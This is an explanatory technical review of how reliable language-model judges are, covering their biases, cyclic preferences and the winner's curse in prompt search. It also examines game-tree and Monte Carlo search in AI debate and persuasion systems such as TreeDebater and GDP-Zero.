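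A rating measures how well a text fits the rubric as the judge interprets it. It misses anything the rubric omits, and a coarse scale hides small differences. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o rated the answers in each pair from 1 to 9, and its most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. The model also gives a probability to every possible score, and averaging the scores weighted by those probabilities can break such ties. If a judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the average is 7.4, so the text ranks above one averaging 7.2 even though the most likely score for both is 7. Among GPT-4o's tied pairs, this average favoured the better answer about 72% of the time. Across models and tasks, it was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

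For debate speeches, the most direct test is *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), which had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches on a five-point scale and compared the results with ratings from 15 people per speech. Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower marks, mainly to machine-made speeches. This unevenness can matter in a search, whereas marking every speech down equally would do no harm because the ranking would stay the same. One large model gave human experts about 4, as people did, but rated speeches by the early model GPT-2 almost two points lower than people did. However, the best judges from several model families rated speeches by GPT-4.1, a newer model, above those by expert debaters.

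### Splitting a vague goal into requirements

Instead of asking for one overall rating, a search can break a vague goal into questions with yes-or-no answers. For a debate speech, "persuasive" might become "states its claim in the first two sentences", "gives a source for each figure" and "answers the strongest objection". In *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), Zhao, Yang and colleagues build a search around this idea. One model splits the user's request into requirements, another writes candidates, and a judge marks each requirement as met or not met. If *v* is 1 for a met requirement and 0 for an unmet one, the fitness over *k* requirements is their average:

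$$g = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_k}{k}$$

The judge also explains what is missing, and the writer uses the explanation to revise the better half of the population. In the experiments, GPT-4.1 nano usually wrote the candidates and the stronger GPT-4o judged them, with four candidates and three rounds of revision.

On difficult instructions with many constraints, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 72% for a single attempt to 95% after the search. The answers became slightly shorter, so padding does not explain the gain. The cost per answer rose from 0.4 to 1.7 cents. On a chart-drawing test, the search raised the score from 46.2 to 59.9, but only to 54.3 when the judge gave numbers without explanations.

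A fitness score that counts the requirements met can rise even when fewer tasks are completed. On 55 software development tasks, evolution raised the share of requirements met from 48.5% for the best initial candidates to 61.9%, compared with 39.9% for the best rival system. But the number of tasks with every requirement met fell from two to one, while the rival completed three. Every requirement earns the same credit, so a search can meet the easy ones in a project and never finish it. Similarly, a speech could include every feature on a list of persuasive features without persuading anyone.

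The judge's ratings also supplied the final scores on at least two of the four tests, and Zhao and colleagues describe no independent scorer for the others. When they checked the judge's consistency, repeated ratings of the same charts agreed closely, even after they added visual noise. This rules out much random error, but the judge could still be making the same mistake every time.

### Position, length and self-preference

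A judge can be very consistent and still wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, almost always repeated its verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but also strongly favoured answers in one position. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so a fair judge would have chosen each position 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B chose its favoured position 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least biased of the 21 judges, was within a fraction of a percentage point of 50%.

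The size of this bias depends on the task as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only four points from an even split in those tests, which used answers to chat questions. When it compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and for 794 of those it chose the second position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) swapped the order of summaries of similar length, and four judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt.

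A fixed order of candidates can ruin an evolutionary search. If the incumbent always comes first, a judge that favours the first position will reject good challengers and the search will stall, while a judge that favours the second will accept almost any challenger. Rating candidates one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because the order of the rubric matters too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that even with the least biased judge, the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases when a balanced mix of rubric orders replaced a fixed one.

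The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements. Zarei and colleagues also let judges declare a tie and had them analyse each summary before choosing. Together these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But most of the improvement came from ties, and the judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. A search with such a judge would need between 3 and 11 comparisons for each usable verdict.

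Length is harder to assess, because a longer answer may also contain more content. In the summaries that Zarei and colleagues first collected, the longer one won 74% of decided comparisons, and winners were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losers. After they made all the summaries similar in length, the longer one won 57%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content by comparing answers with padded versions of themselves. Three of the four judges favoured the padded versions, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. The fourth, Claude, slightly favoured the originals, at −0.12. All four could usually tell a complete answer from one that had been cut short.

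Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. The summary experiment also used two of those judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, and there length clearly mattered for every judge. The difference therefore probably lies in the texts and instructions, so a judge that passes a length test on chat answers should be tested again on debate speeches.

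Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, is the most disputed of the three defects. Counting how often judges pick their own answers can mislead, because those answers may be better. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for wrong answers from a similarly capable model.

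Results conflict on whether models favor their own outputs when judging. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the effect. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a common list, so that writing style could not reveal who had picked them. Self-preference disappeared, but it returned when the researchers labeled a set as the judge's own, even falsely. Style and labels may therefore both contribute, and hiding the author's name removes only the labels.

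If one model writes all the candidates, self-preference doesn't obviously favour any of them. It matters more when comparing evolved prompts with human-written ones, or texts from different models. The effect of any of these biases can also grow during a search, because selection favours candidates that benefit from them.

A judge that agrees with people on one test can still have such defects. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges at matching human preferences between chat answers, but twentieth at identifying correct answers to harder problems.

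### Cycles in a judge's preferences

A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if the order in which it sees the candidates doesn't affect its choices. A search that keeps only the current best candidate could then replace A with C, C with B and B with A. It would record three improvements and end with the candidate it started with.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in judgments of three models' answers to the same instruction. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, cycles occurred in 4% to 8% of cases, most often when the three models were about equally good. Cycles may therefore be more common in the later stages of a search, when the surviving candidates tend to be similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, cycles occurred in 21% to 23% of cases. Position bias caused many of the cycles, but some remained even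 when GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict whichever answer came first.

Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of triples, after excluding every triple in which swapping the order of the answers changed a verdict. Yu and colleagues counted answers instead of triples, and found that 68% belonged to at least one cycle when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge. They also treated a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, which could help complete a cycle. An answer compared with six others belongs to 15 triples, so if 5% of triples were cyclic and independent of one another, more than half of all answers would be in at least one cycle.

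In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, averaging over many instructions removed the cycles between models, but the win rates still didn't fit a single scale of strength. GPT-4-Turbo won half of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If the models fit a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Small discrepancies like this were enough to change the rankings. When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rate against a single opponent, using each of the 20 in turn as that opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank against every opponent.

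A search that scores every debate prompt against one standard opponent has the same problem. Xu and colleagues recommend playing every model against every other and fitting ratings to all the results, which raised the correlation with a human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. To reduce the number of matches, a new model can play only opponents close to its estimated strength, so adding it to a ranking of 20 takes about five pairings. Both methods make the ranking depend less on one opponent, but neither removes the cycles. Debate strategies can also form their own cycles, even with a perfect judge.

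### Evolving the judge before the search

A search can use tasks that have true scores to build a judge for tasks that don't. Teng and colleagues did this with WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent tries to buy a product that matches a request. The true reward gives partial credit, such as when the agent buys the right product in the wrong size.

They first evolved a judge on 500 clothing purchases with known rewards. The judge was a program that extracted evidence from the record of a purchase, called a language model and adjusted its score. After 20 rounds, they chose the version with the smallest average error on 300 other clothing tasks and froze it. They then used the frozen judge, without the true rewards, to guide a 40-round search for a better shopping agent on 500 tasks involving garden, beauty, electronics and grocery products. The judge selected which agent program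 to keep and sent an explanation of each program's failures to GPT-5.5, which wrote the next version.

The table compares this with a fixed rubric and with self-selection, in which GPT-5.5 scored its own programs. Each figure is an average over five runs that started from an unevolved agent with a reward of about 0.31.

| Guide for the search | Score from the guide | True reward, search tasks | True reward, held-out tasks | Held-out tasks fully solved |
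|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | 0.780 | 0.614 | 0.626 | 24.8% |
| Fixed rubric | 0.570 | 0.697 | 0.701 | 37.2% |
| Evolved judge | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.792 | 50.6% |

Self-selection gave the highest scores to the worst agents. The fixed rubric scored agents too harshly, but searches that used it still produced better agents, because ranking candidates correctly matters more in a search than scoring them accurately.

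The evolved judge led the fixed rubric by 0.083 in average true reward, mainly because its searches produced better programs to choose from. Better final selection explains little of the gap. With the fixed rubric, the programs it chose averaged 0.697, while the best program in each run averaged 0.705. Perfect selection would therefore have added only 0.008, about a tenth of the gap.

A judge affects what a search produces because its verdicts and explanations shape every later rewrite. In one case, an agent earned a true reward of 0.83 for buying a rug that matched the request except for its size. The fixed rubric gave the purchase 0.32 and listed the price as a fault, though it was within the limit. A rewrite based on that explanation would try to fix something that already worked. The evolved judge gave the purchase 0.83 and listed only the size as a fault. When Teng and colleagues replayed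 the fixed rubric's searches, they found that it had misidentified the best program in an average of 17 of the 40 rounds, so many rewrites may have started from the wrong one.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. In a separate series of five runs with the same tasks and search budget, the evolved judge led to an average reward of only 0.698, almost exactly what the fixed rubric had achieved in the first series. Averaging the two series would halve the advantage. The evolved judge also gave complete failures an average score of 0.30 to 0.40 in two sets of purchases, when they deserved zero.

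Clothing was scored by the same rule as the other products, which made it easier for the judge to transfer to clothing. For debate, the known rewards would have to be something like human verdicts on past debates. An audience that rewards statistics in a debate about taxes may not reward them in one about school uniforms.

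## Game-tree search that anticipates an opponent's arguments

A score can also help choose the next argument within a single debate. The earlier sugar-tax example supplied the replies and their win probabilities. In a real debate, a language model has to write the possible arguments and replies, and a second model has to estimate how strong each one is.

### A tree of claims and rebuttals

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, built a system of this kind called TreeDebater. It takes part in a simplified Oxford-style debate, in which each side gives a four-minute opening, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute closing. Before the debate, TreeDebater prepares in four steps:

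1. A language model proposes several main claims for its side. Each claim becomes the root of a "rehearsal tree".
2. The model writes several counterarguments to each claim, then counterarguments to those, down to a set depth. The system also searches for evidence for each one. The levels of the tree therefore alternate between the two sides.
3. Two scoring models rate every argument. One estimates how strongly it attacks the argument directly above it. The other estimates how strongly it supports the argument two levels up, which belongs to the same side.
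4. Starting at the bottom, the program adjusts each argument's rating for the best reply to it.

The program also builds trees for claims that the opponent might make.

During the debate, a second kind of tree records what both sides have said, which claims are under attack and how often each has come up. The program uses this record to list possible actions, such as reinforcing a claim or rebutting an attack, and searches the rehearsal trees for material on the same point. A language model receives the actions, the material and the ratings, then chooses what to include and how many words to give each point. The model uses the ratings only as guidance, whereas a chess program plays the move with the best value.

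Two more components revise the draft. A simulated audience comments on it, using records of similar human debates. A speech-time controller converts the draft to audio and has the model rewrite it until it fits the time limit.

The scoring models are small language models trained on arguments about 741 controversial motions. People had labelled each argument high, medium or low impact. The models predicted the right label 67% of the time for support and 72% for attack.

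### Subtracting the best rebuttal

Write *f₀(x)* for an argument's own rating and *fₖ(x)* for its strength after looking *k* replies ahead. TreeDebater calculates

$$f_k(x) = f_0(x) - \gamma \max_{y \in \mathrm{Child}(x)} f_{k-1}(y)$$

For a main claim, *f₀* is its support for the side's position. For a first rebuttal, it is the attack rating, and for anything deeper, it is the average of the attack and support ratings. The maximum follows the minimax assumption that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. The factor γ reduces the weight of replies because a debater may choose not to continue an exchange.

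Suppose γ is 0.8 and the debater is choosing between two claims for the sugar tax. The claim that it would cut health costs is rated 0.8, but its best rebuttal is rated 0.6, so its strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. The claim that drinks companies would use less sugar is rated 0.7, but its best rebuttal is rated only 0.2, so its strength falls to 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.54. A debater who looks one reply ahead would therefore choose the second claim, despite its lower initial rating.

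Looking two replies ahead can reverse it again. Suppose these are the only rebuttals, and the debater can answer the first with a reply worth 0.7 but the second with one worth only 0.1. The first rebuttal's value then falls from 0.6 to 0.04, and the second's falls from 0.2 to 0.12.

| Claim | Own rating | One reply ahead | Two replies ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower health costs | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
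| Less sugar in drinks | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

TreeDebater sets its search depth by the number of remaining speeches in which either side can attack. The side that opens the debate searches three replies ahead.

The rule has a flaw when every rebuttal is weak. If the debater's answer to the second rebuttal were also worth 0.7, that rebuttal would have strength −0.36, and subtracting a negative number would raise the claim from 0.70 to 0.99. The claim would gain credit from a bad reply that a sensible opponent would never make. Setting negative values to zero would represent the opponent's option of saying nothing.

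### What listeners preferred

Wang, Ye and colleagues compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, an earlier system in which four agents search, analyse, write and review. Both systems used the same search engine and underlying model, first Gemini 2.0 Flash and then DeepSeek-V3. Participants from an online research platform listened to the speeches and rated their persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

In one test, both systems wrote the next speech for the same unfinished debate, and a listener chose the better version. With Gemini, TreeDebater won 27 comparisons, lost 17 and tied 16. The claim that listeners preferred it 1.5 times as often comes from these counts, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time if listeners had no preference. The result with DeepSeek was clearer, at 33 wins, 13 losses and 20 ties.

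The other test used whole debates, with four motions for Gemini and seven for DeepSeek. The systems debated each motion twice, swapping sides, and three listeners voted before and after each debate. With Gemini, 46% of votes moved towards TreeDebater's side and 13% towards Agent4Debate's. But eight debates with three listeners each give only 24 pairs of votes, so this means about 11 shifts towards TreeDebater and 3 towards Agent4Debate. With DeepSeek, the figures were 40% and 30%, and Agent4Debate received higher persuasiveness ratings for rebuttals and closings. On four of the seven DeepSeek motions, the same side won whichever system argued for it.

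Agent4Debate was also at a disadvantage because it often exceeded the time limit, and the researchers cut off whatever ran over. Only 13.5% of its closings with Gemini and 5.8% with DeepSeek fitted into two minutes. The cuts can't explain the whole difference, because its openings and rebuttals with DeepSeek almost always fitted, and TreeDebater still won 24 of the comparisons of those speeches and lost 9.

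The advantage might have come from the simulated audience's comments instead of the trees. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested versions that each lacked one kind of tree, but they only counted the kinds of action in the rebuttals and did not ask listeners whether these versions were less persuasive. The version without the record of the debate used a narrower mix of actions than the full system, whose mix was closer to that of human experts. The experiments therefore support the complete system, at least with DeepSeek in single speeches, but they don't show how much looking ahead contributed compared with time control and audience feedback.

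### A genetic algorithm with a move predictor

*LLMs as Debate Partners* (Aryan, 2024) describes DebateBrawl, a debate-practice platform that combines a genetic algorithm with game-tree search. Each candidate strategy is a set of three weights, for ethos (the speaker's credibility), pathos (emotion) and logos (reasoning). In one example the weights are 0.39, 0.27 and 0.33. The genetic algorithm selects, combines and mutates these sets according to debate results and ratings of the arguments.

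A separate move predictor generates possible arguments for both sides, estimates their impact and searches the resulting tree. Aryan says the search can use minimax or Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method, but doesn't specify which one the tests used. The language model then writes its argument using the debate so far, the evolved weights and the prediction. One prediction was "present evidence", with a confidence of 0.50, which is much less informative than a specific rebuttal would be.

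In 23 debates against people, the system averaged 2.72 points out of 10 and its opponents averaged 2.67. Without a measure of how much scores varied, a gap of 0.05 gives no reason to think either side debated better. The two scores tended to rise and fall together, which Aryan takes as a sign that the system adapts to its opponent. Easier topics or more generous scoring in some debates would produce the same pattern.

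The paper also compares DebateBrawl with a plain language model:

| Quality, out of 10 | DebateBrawl | Plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Strategic adaptation | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| Persuasiveness | 7.2 | 5.8 |

These gaps are large, but Aryan doesn't say how many debates they come from or who scored them. A persuasiveness score of 7.2 is also hard to reconcile with an average debate score of 2.72 on a scale of the same length. Aryan reports no significance tests and no results with only the genetic algorithm or only the predictor removed, so the gains can't be credited to either. The genetic algorithm also had little data for comparing strategies. If each of the 23 debates had tested one strategy, even a population of ten would have had only about two debates per strategy.

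The survey percentages are hard to reconcile with the number of respondents. Ten users gave feedback, and the paper reports positive response rates of 85% for improved debating skills and 78% for an appropriate level of challenge. Ten yes-or-no answers can produce only multiples of 10%. The figures might be averages of graded answers, but the paper doesn't describe them that way.

### Sampling possible conversations

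Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its effort on promising branches instead of expanding them all. *AlphaGo* made the method famous by using it to play Go. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) applies it to the choice of the next argument by repeating four steps:

1. Selection follows the tree downwards from the current point in the dialogue, balancing arguments that have done well against those with few trials.
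2. Expansion adds the possible next moves when the path reaches the edge of the tree.
3. Simulation continues the dialogue to a possible end, without adding those later moves to the tree.
4. Backpropagation uses the result to update the value of every move on the path.

After many repetitions, the program plays the argument with the highest value, observes the person's real reply and starts a new search from there.

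Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, showed that game-tree search could work in dialogue without training any models for the task. In their system, GDP-Zero, ChatGPT proposed the moves, wrote both sides of the conversation and estimated the chance of success. The task was to persuade someone to donate to Save the Children. To score a position, the program added the question "Would you like to make a donation?" and had ChatGPT answer it several times as the listener.

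GDP-Zero's branches are types of move, such as an emotional appeal, and at each position *s* it selects the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the move's average score so far, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* controls how much the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1, an emotional appeal has averaged 0.6 over eight trials, and facts about the charity scored 0.5 in their only trial. The square root of the nine total trials is three. The emotional appeal gets 0.6 + 3/9 ≈ 0.93 and the facts get 0.5 + 3/2 = 2.0, so the search tries the facts next despite their lower average, because they have been tried only once.

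Unlike a move in Go, a type of appeal can be worded in many ways and draw many different replies. If the tree stored one unlikely reply, every estimate below it would depend on that reply. GDP-Zero therefore stores the sequence of move types and generates several versions of the conversation for each sequence. In tests of individual components, this approach contributed most to persuasiveness.

When GDP-Zero ran five simulations per response, a ChatGPT judge preferred its response to plain ChatGPT's 50.65% of the time, which is no better than chance. With 50 simulations, the judge preferred GDP-Zero's response 59.32% of the time, but the running time rose from 18 seconds to 740. ChatGPT also simulated the listener during the search, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

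Yu, Chen and Yu therefore also had people talk to the systems, and collected 40 surveys for GDP-Zero, 35 for plain ChatGPT and 36 for a system with expert-designed strategies. On five-point scales, people rated GDP-Zero more convincing than plain ChatGPT (4.38 versus 4.10) and less manipulative (2.29 versus 2.96). The average probability of donating was 0.79 with GDP-Zero and 0.73 with plain ChatGPT, but groups of this size could easily differ that much by chance.

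A potential donor also differs from a debate opponent. GDP-Zero averages over the replies a listener might give, so it can favour moves that a capable opponent would exploit, as in the sugar-tax example. Game-playing versions of Monte Carlo tree search address this by choosing the opponent's moves to minimise the player's result.

*A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called NRPA-GD to tasks that include price negotiations, in which buyer and seller want opposite things. NRPA-GD simulates whole conversations instead of building an explicit tree. It finds the sequence of moves with the best result and makes those moves more likely in the next simulations. If four moves start out equally likely and the step size is 1, one update raises the chosen move's probability from 25% to about 48%.

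Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that NRPA-GD outperforms GDP-Zero and planners that need training, even when it uses a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. They found that language-model judges were biased, and added three human raters. But the raters compared versions of NRPA-GD that used different amounts of search, so their ratings don't show whether it beats other methods. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) instead uses tree search to choose which of several language models should write each turn of a conversation.

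### Replies missing from the tree

All these systems prepare only for replies that a model has generated. In the worked example, the claim about less sugar in drinks had a strength of 0.54 because its best rebuttal was rated 0.2. If the model had failed to generate a rebuttal that deserved a rating of 0.7, the correct strength would have been 0.14. When the search looks one reply ahead and the ratings are accurate, missing replies can only make a claim look stronger than it is. When the search looks further ahead, they can also make it look weaker, because the debater's best answer to a rebuttal may be missing.

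*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) simplifies the problem further by simulating only one user reply to each model output, although it acknowledges that users could react in many ways. A plan that works against the simulated reply may fail if the user gives the next most likely one.

TreeDebater's rehearsal trees contained a similar claim for more than half of the actions available during its debates. This is useful preparation, but the opponent was another system running on the same language model, and a human expert would probably be harder to predict.

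### When deeper search makes worse choices

A search tree that includes every important reply can still mislead if the scores at the bottom are wrong. At each level, minimax takes the highest or lowest score instead of averaging, so it may pick a score that is extreme only because of a mistake. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that this tends to enlarge errors, though deeper search rarely gives worse results in practice.

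Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that searching deeper can make the choice of move worse. He considered regular trees in which every position that calls for a real choice has *m* good moves and *n* bad ones. The scores contain independent random errors, and the search stops before the end of the game. For almost every pattern of errors, and all but finitely many values of *m* and *n*, the chance of choosing a good move approaches *m*/(*m* + *n*) as the search gets deeper, which is the success rate of picking at random. This happens because repeatedly taking maxima and minima makes it increasingly likely that all the available moves end up with the same value.

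Chess programs improve with deeper search, so something in chess must prevent the pathology in which deeper search leads to worse moves. Nau (1982) looked for it by comparing two artificial games in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*. The first, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, uses a board whose squares contain random ones and zeros. Players take turns discarding half the board, and the last square decides the winner. A position's score is the number of ones left. The second game has the same rules, but its board is arranged so that positions close together in the tree have similar strength, as they usually do in chess.

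The table gives the chance of choosing correctly between a winning and a losing move when ten moves remain.

| Moves searched ahead | Random board | Related positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 98.4% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

On the random board, searching eight moves ahead was worse than searching one, even though the scores became more accurate towards the end of the game. In the second game, deeper search helped throughout. At nine moves the search was always right, because it reached the actual results.

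Deeper search can do more harm when each move offers more choices. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, tested random boards with seven moves left. With two choices per move, searching five moves ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 76.2% to 81.1%. With five choices, it lowered the rate from 59.4% to 53.8%. Nau also reports Pearl's finding that, in one class of games, deeper search avoids doing harm only if the error in the scores falls by more than half with each extra level. Pearl found that the harm disappeared when some branches ended early, as chess games do when a player falls into a trap.

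Looking further ahead can sometimes lead to worse moves. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), the fullest explanation of this effect is in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010). The effect is strongest when there are many choices per move, when neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and when the score has few distinct levels, which makes ties more common. In *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008), a model with continuous scores and suitably modelled errors didn't show the effect. The effect isn't widespread in real games, but it occurs in some chess endgames and other restricted positions, and in variants of the board game Kalah.

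Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that Monte Carlo tree search can also get worse with more search in a game where every wrong move loses, even if it scores positions perfectly. Their proof assumes an extreme emphasis on exploration. For a search of 1,000 positions, the exploration constant would have to be at least about 8,500, when results range from −1 to 1. But they also found the effect in experiments under a wide range of less extreme conditions.

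Debate has some of the features that make deeper search risky. A speaker has a huge number of possible replies, and a judge may score them on a scale of only three or five levels. Searching to the end of a debate still leaves evaluation error, unlike in a board game, because someone has to judge who won. Debates with a fixed number of speeches also lack the early endings that help deeper search in chess.

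Other features reduce the risk. One more argument seldom turns a winning case into a losing one, so neighbouring positions should be fairly similar. TreeDebater looks at most three replies ahead, and it scores a claim using the ratings of all the arguments along the way, not only those at the bottom. With γ at 0.8, a rating three replies down counts for about half as much as the claim's own. Nau's theorem therefore doesn't imply that TreeDebater will choose worse claims by looking further ahead, but it does mean we can't assume that it will choose better ones. Finding out would require comparing its choices at each depth with human verdicts, which Wang, Ye and colleagues did not do.

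*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) tested search depth in a related task, where models playing sceptics look for unstated limitations in scientific papers and another model defends the authors. Its tree stops after one level. Searching deeper found only a few more real limitations and substantially increased the share of reported limitations that were false.

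## Random error in the score and the winner's curse

Minimax tends to select scores that are extreme only because of error. A search over prompts has the same weakness, because it keeps whichever candidate scores highest. Suppose four debate prompts would each win exactly half of their debates in the long run. After 20 debates each, the highest-scoring prompt will have won about 12 on average, so it will look like an improvement even though it is no better than the others.

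### Why the best score is usually too high

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. Researchers who study prompt search usually call this effect the winner's curse.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors can change which option is chosen.

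If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overestimate is the standard deviation of the errors multiplied by κ_K, the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. κ_K is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Real differences between the options shrink the overestimate, because luck then decides the winner less often. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the multiplier falls from 0.85 to 0.54. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which replaced the original 0.22 after a reader noticed a mistake in the simulation.

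### How much of the winner's lead is real

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply this reasoning to searches in which a language model writes *K* rewrites of the incumbent. The true effects of the rewrites vary with standard deviation *s*, the true spread. The search sees each effect plus a random error with standard deviation *e*, the score noise. If one question contributes a variance of *v*, then *n* questions give *e*² = *v*/*n*. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences:

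$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

The measured effects have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²), so the best of *K* rewrites scores κ_K times that much above the average rewrite. High scorers are partly good and partly lucky, in proportion to the two variances. On average, a fraction *h*² of the winner's lead is therefore real, and the rest is overstatement:

$$\text{overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K$$

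Four rewrites might have a true spread of 2 percentage points and a variance of 0.05 per question, which is roughly the variance when a rewrite changes whether the answer is correct on one question in twenty. With 16 questions, *e*² is 0.05/16, so *e* is 5.6 points and *h*², the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences, is only 0.11.

| Questions | Score noise *e* | Reliability *h*² | Winner's measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
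|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 0.11 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Perfect scoring would raise the winner's real lead only to 2.1 points, because the four rewrites differ so little. That lead is over the average rewrite, not the incumbent. If the average rewrite is 2 points worse than the incumbent, a winner with a real lead of 0.7 points is still 1.3 points worse than the incumbent.

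Testing more candidates does not make up for testing each one on too few questions. Scoring 16 rewrites on 16 questions takes 256 answers, as many as scoring four rewrites on 64. In this model both give a real lead of about 1.2 points, but the overstatement is 9.3 points with 16 rewrites and 2.3 with four. Debates require more trials for the same precision. The result of a single debate has a variance of about 0.25 for a prompt that wins half the time, five times the figure in the example, so matching the last row of the table would take 1,280 debates per prompt.

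Because all the rewrites in one generation compete with the same incumbent on the same questions, they share some of their error. This shared error moves all their scores up or down together and can't affect which rewrite wins, so Hu and Tang's full formula includes only the remaining error in *e*.

Accepting only rewrites that appear to beat the incumbent adds a further overstatement. A single rewrite that truly lowers performance by 5.6 points, which equals the score noise with 16 questions, still appears to be an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, it appears to gain 2.9 points on average, so its score overstates its effect by 8.5 points.

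### Inflated scores in prompt searches

Hu and Tang tested these ideas mainly on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The TREC task is to sort questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they call for, and the Banking77 task is to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. GSM8K is the school maths test used for Promptbreeder. Each search began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the program gave the model the current instruction and four mistakes made with it, and the model wrote four rewrites. The program kept the highest-scoring rewrite if it beat the current instruction on the selection set, a rule known as greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang measured true performance on 600 held-out questions.

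In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out questions. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first generation improved on the starting instruction. Across tasks and models, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation improved on the incumbent, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to produce the rewrites made little difference. When Hu and Tang picked each generation's winner by its score on 16 questions, its real lead was 1% to 51% of its measured lead. The formula predicted this fraction to within about 6 percentage points on average, although its inputs came from the same data.

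For the main experiment, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run and used new held-out questions. The table gives averages over eight greedy searches for each combination of model and task. The real gain is the rise in held-out accuracy, and the inflation is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Inflation, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Inflation, 256 questions |
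|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

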